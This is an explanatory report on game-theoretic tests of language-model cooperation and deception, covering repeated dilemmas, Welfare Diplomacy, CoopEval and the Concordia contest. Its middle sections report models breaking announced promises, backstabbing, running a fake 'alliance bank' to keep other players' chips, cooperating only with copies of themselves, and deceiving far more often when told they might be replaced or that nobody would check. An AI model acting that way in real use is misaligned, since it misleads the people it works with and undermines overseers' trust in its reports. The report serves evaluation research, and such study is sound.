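
People cooperated much more when the game might continue than when they knew it would stop, even though the expected length was the same. They didn't follow the theory exactly, since about a fifth of choices in the four-round game were cooperative.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) studied longer games with a known end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) summarizes their findings as showing that people cooperate at high rates in early rounds and that cooperation breaks down towards the end. So people do take the last round into account, but they don't reason backward from it all the way to the first round.

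Zheng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Like people, the models cooperated more when they might meet again, but they were less sensitive than people to changes in the game. With the payoffs the researchers used (100, 65 and 35), selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least about 0.54. A chance of 0.75 was therefore high enough, but 0.5 was not quite.

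### Last rounds with language models

A tester has to know when the agents believed the game would end. In an earlier release of their own study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared models' cooperation with what backward induction predicts when players know a game's maximum length. They later found from the transcripts that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts had given the models only the current round number. The models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15, which would look irrational if they had known the end was coming but looks sensible for players who hadn't been told. The researchers therefore withdrew the comparison.

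Even a model that mentions the horizon may draw a strange conclusion from it. In one condition of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, so *d* was only 0.25. An OpenAI model noted this but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game went on. Among the explanations in this condition that the coders agreed on, Google's Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148, and the OpenAI model in three of ten. Ten explanations are too few to establish much, but they suggest that the OpenAI model cooperated partly because it neglected the horizon.

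Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar weakness in Qwen 2.5, an older model family that runs on a researcher's own computer. Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. People in the same game reduce their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every model size.

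The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to how the game's length was described. But when Teo told it that it was in the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. He concludes that the model had associated indefinite games with cooperation and wasn't working out what each round was worth. A tester who saw only the last round could easily have mistaken the model's contributions for generosity.

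*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 25 models in 38 games. The prompts for the cooperation games gave the number of rounds, usually ten. Three of the models handled the end of these games very differently from one another.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | In round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
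|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 and then stopped completely. This fits the profitable plan against tit-for-tat, and the model's explanations also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all, so its cooperation could fall very little at the end.

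Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since people cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round, but he acknowledges that the model may simply not have applied backward induction. The comparison with people is also less striking than it looks, because the frontier models played against programmed strategies, some of which always cooperate, whereas people usually play against other people who are also thinking about the last round.

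Opus 4.6 may not have changed its behaviour in the last round. If it responded to its partners as it did over the whole game, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of them had cooperated in round 9. The fall from nearly 100% could then reflect the mix of opponents, with no endgame effect. Reporting last-round cooperation only with partners who had just cooperated would be more informative, because in those cases an agent that pursues win-win outcomes has reason to continue cooperating and a selfish one has reason to stop.

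Each frontier model also played each game only once against each opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro is more reliable than either figure alone, because both faced the same opponents and one of them never cooperated in the last round.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Changing how players win can turn a zero-sum game such as Diplomacy into a mixed-motive one. In this 1959 board game, seven players control European powers, negotiate with each other and move military units around a map to capture supply centres. The first to hold 18 of the 34 centres wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the map and the moves but changes three rules.

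- After each winter, players receive Welfare Points equal to their supply centres minus their military units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
- Players try to maximize their own Welfare Points, and nobody wins.

A country with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. If it disbands all its units, it earns five points but can't defend itself. All seven countries would do well if they disarmed together, but each might then be tempted to rebuild an army and take its neighbours' centres.

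The researchers considered other ways of scoring Diplomacy. Some existing systems divide a fixed pot among the players, which keeps the game constant-sum. Scoring each player by the square root of their number of centres would make it non-zero-sum, but players could then occupy the neutral centres and do nothing. Disarmament is a better test of cooperation because players must agree on a schedule and deter cheating. They must also bargain over who gets which neutral centres, even when everyone wants peace.

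Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the game with at least six players to check that rational players could disarm. Under the plan they analysed, everyone disarms in the same year, and if anyone breaks the agreement, the others seize that player's centres. The earlier they disarm, the more points they all earn. The plan is a Nash equilibrium for every disarmament year except the one two years before the end (year eight of a ten-year game). A player can gain by cheating in that year because the others have too little time to retaliate.

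The experiments used ten-year games between copies of the same model. The main measure was root Nash welfare, the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average yearly points. Unlike a total, it falls to zero if any player gets nothing. Under the best plan for the full map, six players get five centres each, the seventh gets four, and everyone disarms after the first year. This plan's root Nash welfare is about 4.8.

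The second measure, exploitability, was how much a player could gain by turning on the others. The researchers' exploiter first played as a peaceful GPT-4 agent. Once three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units left, it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. When it had more than ten centres or only two years remained, it disarmed to collect its points.

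Of the models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, followed by Claude 2.0, and many of the others did no better than random play. GPT-4's agents took neutral centres, soon began disbanding their units and never rearmed. Allowing more rounds of messages increased welfare. But a single exploiter could take advantage of the peaceful agents, which disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours and continued to treat them as well-intentioned. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, so the size of the exploiters' gain is uncertain.

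The same model behaved differently under the original rules. GPT-4's agents often tried to enter occupied provinces, planned attacks on third parties and described their own aggression as "defensive". Players also captured far more centres from each other than in Welfare Diplomacy. Only the rules and the matching instructions had changed, so a difference in disposition can't explain the change in behaviour.

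Mukobi and colleagues present the game as a benchmark of cooperative capabilities, and its design is better suited to measuring those than motives. The prompts tell agents to maximize their own points, and disarming is a good way to do this if the neighbours disarm too. To learn about motives, a tester could give an agent an undefended neighbour near the end of the game, when nobody could retaliate and the agent would have to give up points to leave the neighbour alone.

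Later researchers have mainly used the game for other purposes. *DSGBench* includes it among several strategy games, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses it to study agents that communicate through machine translation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a tool for testing language models, keeps the standard game instead. The translation study shortened the game to four years, with five rounds of messages in each phase. In the simplified version of the game, cheating pays if disarming happens in the second of four years, so agents might have reason to stay armed longer than in a ten-year game. Testers who compare results across these studies therefore need to check the length of the game as well as the model.

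## Lies and promises as recorded moves

When players can talk, a designer can record what each agent announces and compare it with what the agent does next. The final score doesn't include this information, so two agents may both finish with 50 points even though one kept every promise and the other broke them all. But a broken promise isn't always a lie, so the designer has to define deception before counting it.

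### What counts as deception

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The table applies this definition to a fisher who shares a lake with others.

| The fisher's conduct | Is it deception? |
|---|---|
| He promises to take 10 tonnes while planning to take 30, and the others believe him | Yes |
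| He makes the same promise, but nobody believes him | No, only an attempt |
| He promises to take 10 tonnes, means it, and changes his mind after hearing the others' plans | No, because he told the truth about his plan |
| He reports that the lake is full because he misread the gauge | No, because he believes it too |
| He knows the gauge is broken and keeps quiet so that the others will go on trusting it | Yes, although he said nothing false |
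| He promises whatever sounds good without having thought about his catch | Unclear, because he may not care what the others believe |

(The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for talk that is indifferent to the truth is "bullshit".)

A poker bluff also meets the definition, since the bluffer wants the others to believe he has a hand he doesn't. It differs from fraud because everyone at the table has agreed to a game with bluffing. An agent that bluffs in such a game may still be unwilling to deceive people who haven't agreed to it.

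Testers can't directly observe what a language model believes or intends, so they need other evidence. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the information given to the agent. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, ignorance can't explain the false claim. Game designers have mainly used three other methods: asking agents to declare their intentions and comparing these with their actions, logging private reasoning alongside public messages, and writing rules that openly permit lying or give deceivers their own role.

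### When a promise is worth believing

Cheap talk means messages that don't directly affect the payoffs and don't bind anyone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever his partner says. Whatever he plans to do, he wants his partner to cooperate, so he always promises to cooperate himself. A partner who understands this ignores the promise.

A promise can be worth more in a stag hunt. In the version where two hare hunters get in each other's way, a hunter who promises to hunt the stag earns 4 by keeping his word and 3 by breaking it if his partner believes him, so even a selfish hunter keeps it. A hunter who expects his partner to doubt him may choose the hare and still promise to hunt the stag, because he earns 3 instead of 2 if his partner hunts the stag after all. If a hare is always worth 3, as in the first stag hunt in this report, this reason for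 lying also disappears.

An agent that tells the truth in a stag hunt may have had nothing to gain by lying, so a tester who wants to measure honesty needs a game in which a lie would benefit the agent.

In GovSim, agents overused the resource about a fifth more when the researchers removed the group chat. But agents with the chat could discuss anything, including how fast the fish grow back, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of promises.

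### Declared attacks in a shared biosphere

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, a preprint from June 2026, tests a much narrower kind of talk. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, hold black blocks (polluting industry), green blocks (clean industry) and red blocks (military force). They share a stock of brown blocks (the biosphere). Each turn, the stock loses one brown block for every black block, and one for every red block that its owner's green blocks don't offset. Each agent starts with 5 black, 10 green and 5 red, so the group initially uses up 100 brown blocks a turn, which would total 4,000 over a full game of 40 turns at that rate.

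Agents build new blocks and may attack one neighbour per turn. An attacker with more red blocks than its target wins and takes some of the target's industry. An agent with no industry left is eliminated. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Otherwise the agents that last 40 turns win together, unless one of them has eliminated all the rest.

The researchers also told the agents that green industry could create new biosphere blocks, which the program didn't allow. An agent that ran down the biosphere may therefore have expected to repair it later. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the researchers deceived the agents, but an agent that passed on the claim would only have been mistaken.

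In most of the main runs, agents could declare whom they would attack on the next turn, or that they would attack nobody. The researchers counted a declaration as a lie if it didn't match the agent's next act, and they distinguished three types of lie.

- In a bluff, the agent announces an attack and doesn't attack.
- In a diversion, it announces one target and attacks another.
- In a backstab, it promises peace and then attacks.

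The researchers matched about 18,700 declarations with the acts that followed. Agents lied in 44% of declarations when the prompt didn't mention lying, and in 65% when it permitted lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. In some runs, agents could also see how truthful each neighbour had been, which hardly changed the overall rate of lying but made backstabs rarer.

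The 44% probably overstates how often the agents lied. They declared their attacks a turn ahead and then saw their neighbours' new holdings. An agent that found its target newly armed had a good reason to choose another, but the researchers' method counts that switch as a diversion. The low figure for backstabs is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all declarations, so it could be low simply because agents seldom promised peace.

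The declarations had mixed effects on the game. The table covers runs that started with 6,000 to 10,000 brown blocks.

| Condition | Biosphere left at the end | Agents still in the game at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 26% | 65% |
| Declarations | 40% | 26% |
| Declarations, lying permitted | 46% | 40% |
| Declarations, reputations visible | 54% | 32% |
| Declarations, lying permitted, reputations visible | 61% | 47% |

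The biosphere collapsed in 40% of runs without declarations and 7% of runs with them. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and fewer agents lasted to the end. (The last column apparently includes agents that were still in the game when the biosphere collapsed and everyone lost, since the 65% otherwise couldn't exceed the 60% of runs that avoided a collapse.) Declarations would therefore seem to help or hurt depending on whether a tester measured biosphere collapses or remaining agents.

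Permission to lie improved both figures, which seems odd. Agents with that permission also fought more, and battles destroy the red blocks that can use up the biosphere. The agents may therefore have preserved the biosphere by destroying each other's armies, without any cooperation.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents how much of the biosphere remained. When the biosphere started with 10,000 blocks, informed agents preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for uninformed ones, perhaps because they saw that enough remained for them to be careless. The paper's abstract reports the opposite result. The rate of lying stayed between 65% and 70%, though agents used more bluffs and fewer diversions.

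### Plans, announcements and acts

To distinguish a lie from a change of mind, a tester can ask an agent for its plan before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of five agents in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, saw all the announcements and chose their moves. Afterwards they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and saw their own ratings again in the next round. They were prompted to maximize their own payout.

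The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups that all ran the same model. Each figure comes from 20 games.

| Game | Main difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill, so others help pay for an expensive dish | 96.7% | 98.4% | 26.7% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 98.6% | 36.6% |
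| Fishing | The lake collapses if the total catch is too high | 74.2% | 10.1% | 53.8% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must give up a point, or all lose 5 | 29.2% | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| Public goods | Free-riders share what others contribute | 25.5% | 87.6% | 19.8% |
| Weakest Link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games. Llama kept to about nine in ten of its announcements in the fishing game and almost none in the Diner's Dilemma.

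Where agents broke nearly all their announcements, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaches rather than changing their minds later. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. An agent that offers to volunteer and then hears someone else offer has a sensible reason to withdraw. Without access to the private plans, as in the biosphere game, a tester would have counted all of these breaches as lies.

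Even a planned breach doesn't reveal whether an agent is cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, each diner earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but anyone who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so they earned 2 each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99, almost the best possible result for the group. Average trust was below 1.2 in both groups, on a scale where 1 meant that the other player would definitely defect or lie, so few agents can have believed these announcements. By Ward and colleagues' definition, most of these lies were failed attempts to deceive.

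Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. A group's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so Claude's final payoff of 6.07 implies that its agents were contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens on average. GPT-5.2's final payoff of 5.03 implies an average contribution of less than 0.1, so its agents were mostly announcing truthfully that they would give nothing.

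Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. If everyone chooses the highest effort, everyone gets the highest possible payoff, so an agent that expects the others to do this has no reason to mislead them. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, where lying could increase an agent's payoff, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

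Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents instead, it earned 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The researchers suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk.

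That can't be the whole explanation. Llama broke almost all of its announcements when it played with copies of itself. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 points.

When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them lied about ordering the cheap dish in the first round. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they still earned only 2 points each. A tester who measured cooperation by trust ratings would have seen a great improvement, even though cooperation had not improved.

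### An informal test of betrayal

*So Long Sucker*, a forum post from January 2026, reports on 162 games of the 1950 board game of that name, in which the winner must eventually betray any allies. The players, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, could send public messages and write private notes. The post reports 107 cases in which a model's notes contradicted its messages. In one, a player planned to eliminate Yellow while publicly proposing an alliance with Yellow.

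In its best-known trick, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then kept the chips and declared the bank closed. Gemini won 9% of the short games, which lasted about 17 turns, and 90% of the long ones, which lasted about 54. GPT-OSS's win rate fell from 67% to 10%. The paper concludes that short tests underestimate a model's ability to deceive.

In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared. The copies instead exchanged messages about a "rotation protocol" for taking turns, and each won about a quarter of the games. The author attributes this to Gemini exploiting weaker players and cooperating with equals. Gemini may also have predicted that copies of itself would detect the trick.

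GPT-OSS never wrote a private note, which the author takes as a sign that it was bullshitting rather than lying. That inference seems weak, since a model can keep track of the truth without using an optional notepad.

One reader also pointed out that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception, because a player could offer a deal and openly state the chance of betraying it. Skilled players might learn to tell the truth early and believe nobody near the end. The same reader doubted that games between better agents would resolve the question, because a change in how much they deceive could come from their dispositions or from the different strategies that suit skilled players.

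Another reader played against the models and found that Kimi lost track of who held which chips and credited the reader with eliminating players who were still in the game. Such claims are errors by the definition above. The author agreed that Kimi struggled to keep track of the game. The reader also noted that Gemini's opponents were three smaller open models, so its 90% win rate may reflect weak competition more than skilful lying.

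### Choosing to be a deceiver

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which agents choose in advance whether to deceive. Five players go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. Only defectors learn the other players' roles.

A mission has up to five events. In each, the players pass around a hand of cards and secretly play one card apiece, which may help or harm the mission. They then see the shuffled cards, discuss who played what and vote on whether to go on. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone of being a defector.

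Cooperators sometimes have only harmful cards to play. Even five perfect cooperators would play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions, so a defector can plausibly blame bad luck. The researchers set the points so that defectors would earn more on average, to make up for the risk of exposure. An agent that chooses to defect may therefore just be trying to score well. (The player with the most points wins, so this is a test of deception rather than of the search for win-win outcomes.)

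The researchers wrote ten stories for the same rules, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Twelve models, none newer than 2025, played more than 1,000 games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The story greatly affected how often some models cooperated. Gemma 3 27B cooperated 100% of the time in the insurance story and 12% of the time in the policing story.

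Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically. That conclusion is harsh on Claude, which did most of its defecting in two stories. One was the fantasy quest, which is openly a game. In the second, the mission is a crime and the defectors side with undercover police, so defecting is arguably the ethical choice. In the other eight stories, Claude chose to defect only about 0.5% of the time.

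The researchers had GPT-4o classify the defectors' misleading messages, and people who checked 100 cases mostly agreed with its labels. In the successful deceptions, ten of the twelve models never told an outright falsehood. Most steered the discussion instead, and both Gemma models always shifted the blame. A test that counted only false statements would have missed nearly all of these deceptions.

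### Lies within the rules

If the rules allow lying, an agent that lies may be playing fairly, like a poker player. This is a good defence of the defectors in LieCraft and of agents that were allowed to lie in the biosphere game, but it is weaker where the rules didn't mention lying. Shi and colleagues told agents how the announcements worked but not whether they had to be true, so an agent could reasonably have treated the announcements as part of the contest.

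A designer can test this defence by adding games in which the rules forbid false declarations but the program still accepts them, so an agent that lies can't claim to be playing fairly. The biosphere game had no such condition. It would also help to include someone outside the contest, such as an inspector who asks each agent for an honest account of its catch.

The wording of the rules can also give an agent the idea of lying. In the biosphere game, permission to lie raised the rate of lying by 21 percentage points. Even a prompt that doesn't mention lying can suggest it. Shi and colleagues asked agents separately what they would do and what they would announce, and later told them that their "ACTUAL" choice was private. To address this, researchers can run the same game with and without each suspect phrase and report both results.

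Xu and colleagues applied this method to professional tasks rather than games. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as telling the agent that it might be replaced if it missed a deadline or that nobody would check its work. Across nine models and three kinds of task, the added conditions raised the rate of deception by an average of 42 percentage points. In tasks with many steps, Grok 4.5 looked like one of the most honest models under neutral conditions, with a deception rate of 3%, but the added conditions raised that rate to nearly 100%.

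Stronger temptations to deceive don't always produce more lies. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tasks when given one incentive to do so. With added pressure, conflicting goals and an easy opportunity, it deceived in only 19.3% and refused in 57%, probably because the invitation to deceive had become too obvious. A game that draws a lot of attention to lying could therefore make an agent look more honest than it is.

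### Misleading without a false statement

An agent can mislead people without saying anything false, so a tester should also measure what the listeners come to believe. Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner will go after the stag. His message raises her estimate to 90%, and then he takes the hare. The message has moved her further from the truth, whatever its wording. The tester can privately ask for her estimate before and after the message, or run the same round without the message to see whether she would have acted differently.

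This measures the false belief in Ward and colleagues' definition but not the intention behind it. An honest partner who changed his mind would have misled her just as much, so the tester also needs a record of what the partner planned before he spoke.

That record may not show the agent's real motive. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a private plan is also text the model generates, and may not reflect the process that produces the model's choices. Still, where lying was most common, agents nearly always followed their private plans rather than their announcements, so the plans were useful for predicting behaviour even if the stated reasons were wrong.

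A tester can learn more about an agent's motives by removing the reward for lying. If each diner pays for his own meal, the cheap dish is worth 3 to him and the expensive one 2, whatever the others order. An agent that lied to make the others pay for its dinner should now stop, because it no longer can. Llama's habit of announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one might well continue, since it never had an obvious payoff.

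Olson and colleagues also multiplied every reward by ten, and most of the open models hardly changed how often they defected. That is sensible, since the better role stays the same. Some models did respond when only the reward for exposing a defector rose, which suggests that they were weighing the risks.

### Better liars and better detectors

In LieCraft, the models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at deceiving when they defected. Olson and colleagues worry that every improvement in detecting lies comes with an improvement in telling them. They chose not to build a training system around the game because it might produce more capable deceivers. The commenter who predicted an arms race in ozb's training world likewise expected agents to evolve increasingly complicated ways of checking whether others were cooperating.

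The evidence for such an arms race is limited. It comes from comparing twelve models at one time, and strong models tend to be good at many things. It doesn't show that training an agent to detect lies makes it a better liar.

Recorded moves also give the tester an advantage over the players. A program can compare a declared catch with the actual catch, so a more persuasive agent can't fool it. But agents may switch to forms of deception that the program doesn't check. When agents in the biosphere game could see each other's records, they backstabbed less but lied roughly as often overall. A record of catches also would not have exposed Gemini's bank before it closed, because until then Gemini had only offered to look after the chips.

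## Who the other players are

A cooperation score depends on both an agent and its partners, because the same strategy can do well in one group and badly in another. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, and in cross-play, it plays with different agents. The table gives the average points that three simple strategies would earn in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs. In the equal mix, each strategy meets one partner of each kind. In the friendlier mix, it meets three reciprocators, one cooperator and one defector.

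| Strategy | Self-play | Equal mix | Friendlier mix | Only defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Reciprocates (tit-for-tat) | 30 | 23 | 25.8 | 9 |
| Always defects | 10 | 24.7 | 20.4 | 10 |

The defector comes last in self-play but first in the equal mix, and adding two more reciprocators puts it last again. Counting cooperative moves instead of points doesn't remove this dependence on the other players, because a reciprocator following the same rule cooperates in all ten rounds with a copy of itself but in only one round with a defector.

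Self-play also can't distinguish the first two strategies, because neither is ever paired with a partner that would exploit it. A language model's results can differ just as much between self-play and play with other models. In the Diner's Dilemma described earlier, Llama agents did very well among themselves, but a lone Llama agent earned almost nothing among four Claude agents.

### Residents and visitors

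Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward, separates the rules of a game from the players in it. It includes a "background population" of other players, some of whom were kept out of training so that the agents could be tested with partners they had never met.

An agent can be tested with background players in two arrangements. In resident mode, copies of the agent form the majority and a few background players join them. If those players are exploiters, this shows whether the copies can protect their cooperation. In visitor mode, the agent joins a majority of background players who may already have their own way of cooperating. A visitor to the fishery at Alanya, for example, would have to notice that everyone moves to the next spot each day, and then do the same.

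### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest that applied this method to language models. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which managed the agent's memory and prompts.

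The agents played in five text-based settings. In four of them, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The fifth was a reality show made up of small games such as the stag hunt. Teams practised on public scenarios for two months, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar players, some of whom offered no opportunity to cooperate.

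The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they had probably tuned the agents to those settings and partners.

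The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. The organisers rated all the agents with Elo, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two players' ratings means a more predictable result.

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' players (rank of 26) | Elo among the finalists (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
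| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The first-round leader, megamind, fell to last place in the final once its partners changed. Some of this is noise. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point lead means doing better in only about 53% of comparisons, so megamind and cgcal were almost level in the first round. The 128-point gap in the final corresponds to about 68%. Three other ranking methods put megamind fourth in the final rather than last, but all three ranked cgcal first.

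The teams' descriptions suggest a reason. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which may have worked better against the organisers' characters than against other contestants. Cgcal looked for common ground between the agents while factoring in its own profit.

Two teams tried to recognise the arrangement itself. One gave its agent a way to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another's agent switched strategy depending on whether it had found likely colluders. Both finished near the bottom. A better version of this trick would be a problem for testers, though, because an agent that cooperated only with its own copies would look good in resident mode. (One participant described the contest as zero-sum and built an agent to manipulate the others' reasoning.)

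Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The change in ranking is the more lasting result, because it came from changing the partners while keeping the model the same.

### CoopEval

*CoopEval*, published in April 2026, varies the rules of interaction as well as the partners. Its six agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts omit the games' names and tell each agent to maximise its own points.

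The benchmark has four main games. The first two are the Prisoner's Dilemma and a small Traveler's Dilemma with four price levels. In the third, three players can each contribute to a pot that grows by half before they divide it equally. The fourth is a trust game in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The researchers ran each game once without any mechanism to support cooperation, and then with four kinds of mechanism that can make cooperation worthwhile.

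- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see their partners' recent record. A fuller version adds the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them. Its published plan depends on who else has delegated, so it can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
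- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents write the proposals themselves and vote on which one to use.

The researchers tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They rescaled the payoffs so that a model scores 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The "mean" score is a model's average payoff across all these combinations.

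The "fitness" score measures how well each model would do if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. All six models start with equal shares of a simulated population. At each step, the researchers multiply a model's share by *e* to the power of 0.1 × its payoff, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1. If one model earns one point more than another, its share grows by about 10% relative to the other's at each step. A model's fitness is its payoff against the population that remains after 1,000 steps.

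| Mechanism | Mean, all models | Fitness, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(The reputation games have no fitness score because partners change every round.)

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games, but it earned the least and largely disappeared from the adapting population. With a mechanism, adaptation instead removed the models that kept disrupting cooperation.

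The two scores can therefore rank models differently. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started second-best and finished second-worst. Claude averaged 0.85 points in that game before adaptation, less than the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes, and 1.15 afterwards. *CoopEval* says Claude was sometimes "overly nice" and did better once the occasional defectors had become rarer, though its results varied greatly between repetitions. For a developer who can't choose a model's partners, the mean is probably more useful than fitness, which describes how a model does after the worst partners have gone.

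Oddly, under the reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier for models to use because they state the new incentives openly, whereas models have to interpret a record. He also stresses that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system that gave the agents a shared rule for judging each other might do much better.

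### The agent or the institution?

A contract can make even a selfish agent cooperate. For example, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

With the contract in force, Row earns 3 by cooperating, whatever Column does. Defecting would earn Row 2 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects. A selfish player and a generous one would therefore both cooperate, so a tester can't learn their motives from that move.

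*CoopEval* proves something similar for the other mechanisms. If a game has an outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium, then mediation and contracts can each sustain that outcome among entirely selfish players. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can also sustain it if another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The models' written reasoning fits this account, since they most often justified their choices by their own payoff.

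The same six models rose from 0.07 without a mechanism to 0.80 with contracts, and the institution caused that rise. This is useful to someone who designs a marketplace for agents and cannot control their goals, but a developer who wants to know what a model will do without contracts will learn more from the 0.07.

Differences between models under one mechanism reflect the models, but they also depend on the mechanism. Gemini without reasoning had the highest mean score under repetition and under contracts, and the lowest under both kinds of reputation. Its score with contracts was 1.14, more than a player gets when everyone cooperates. That is a sign of profitable play, and some of the profit came from the other players.

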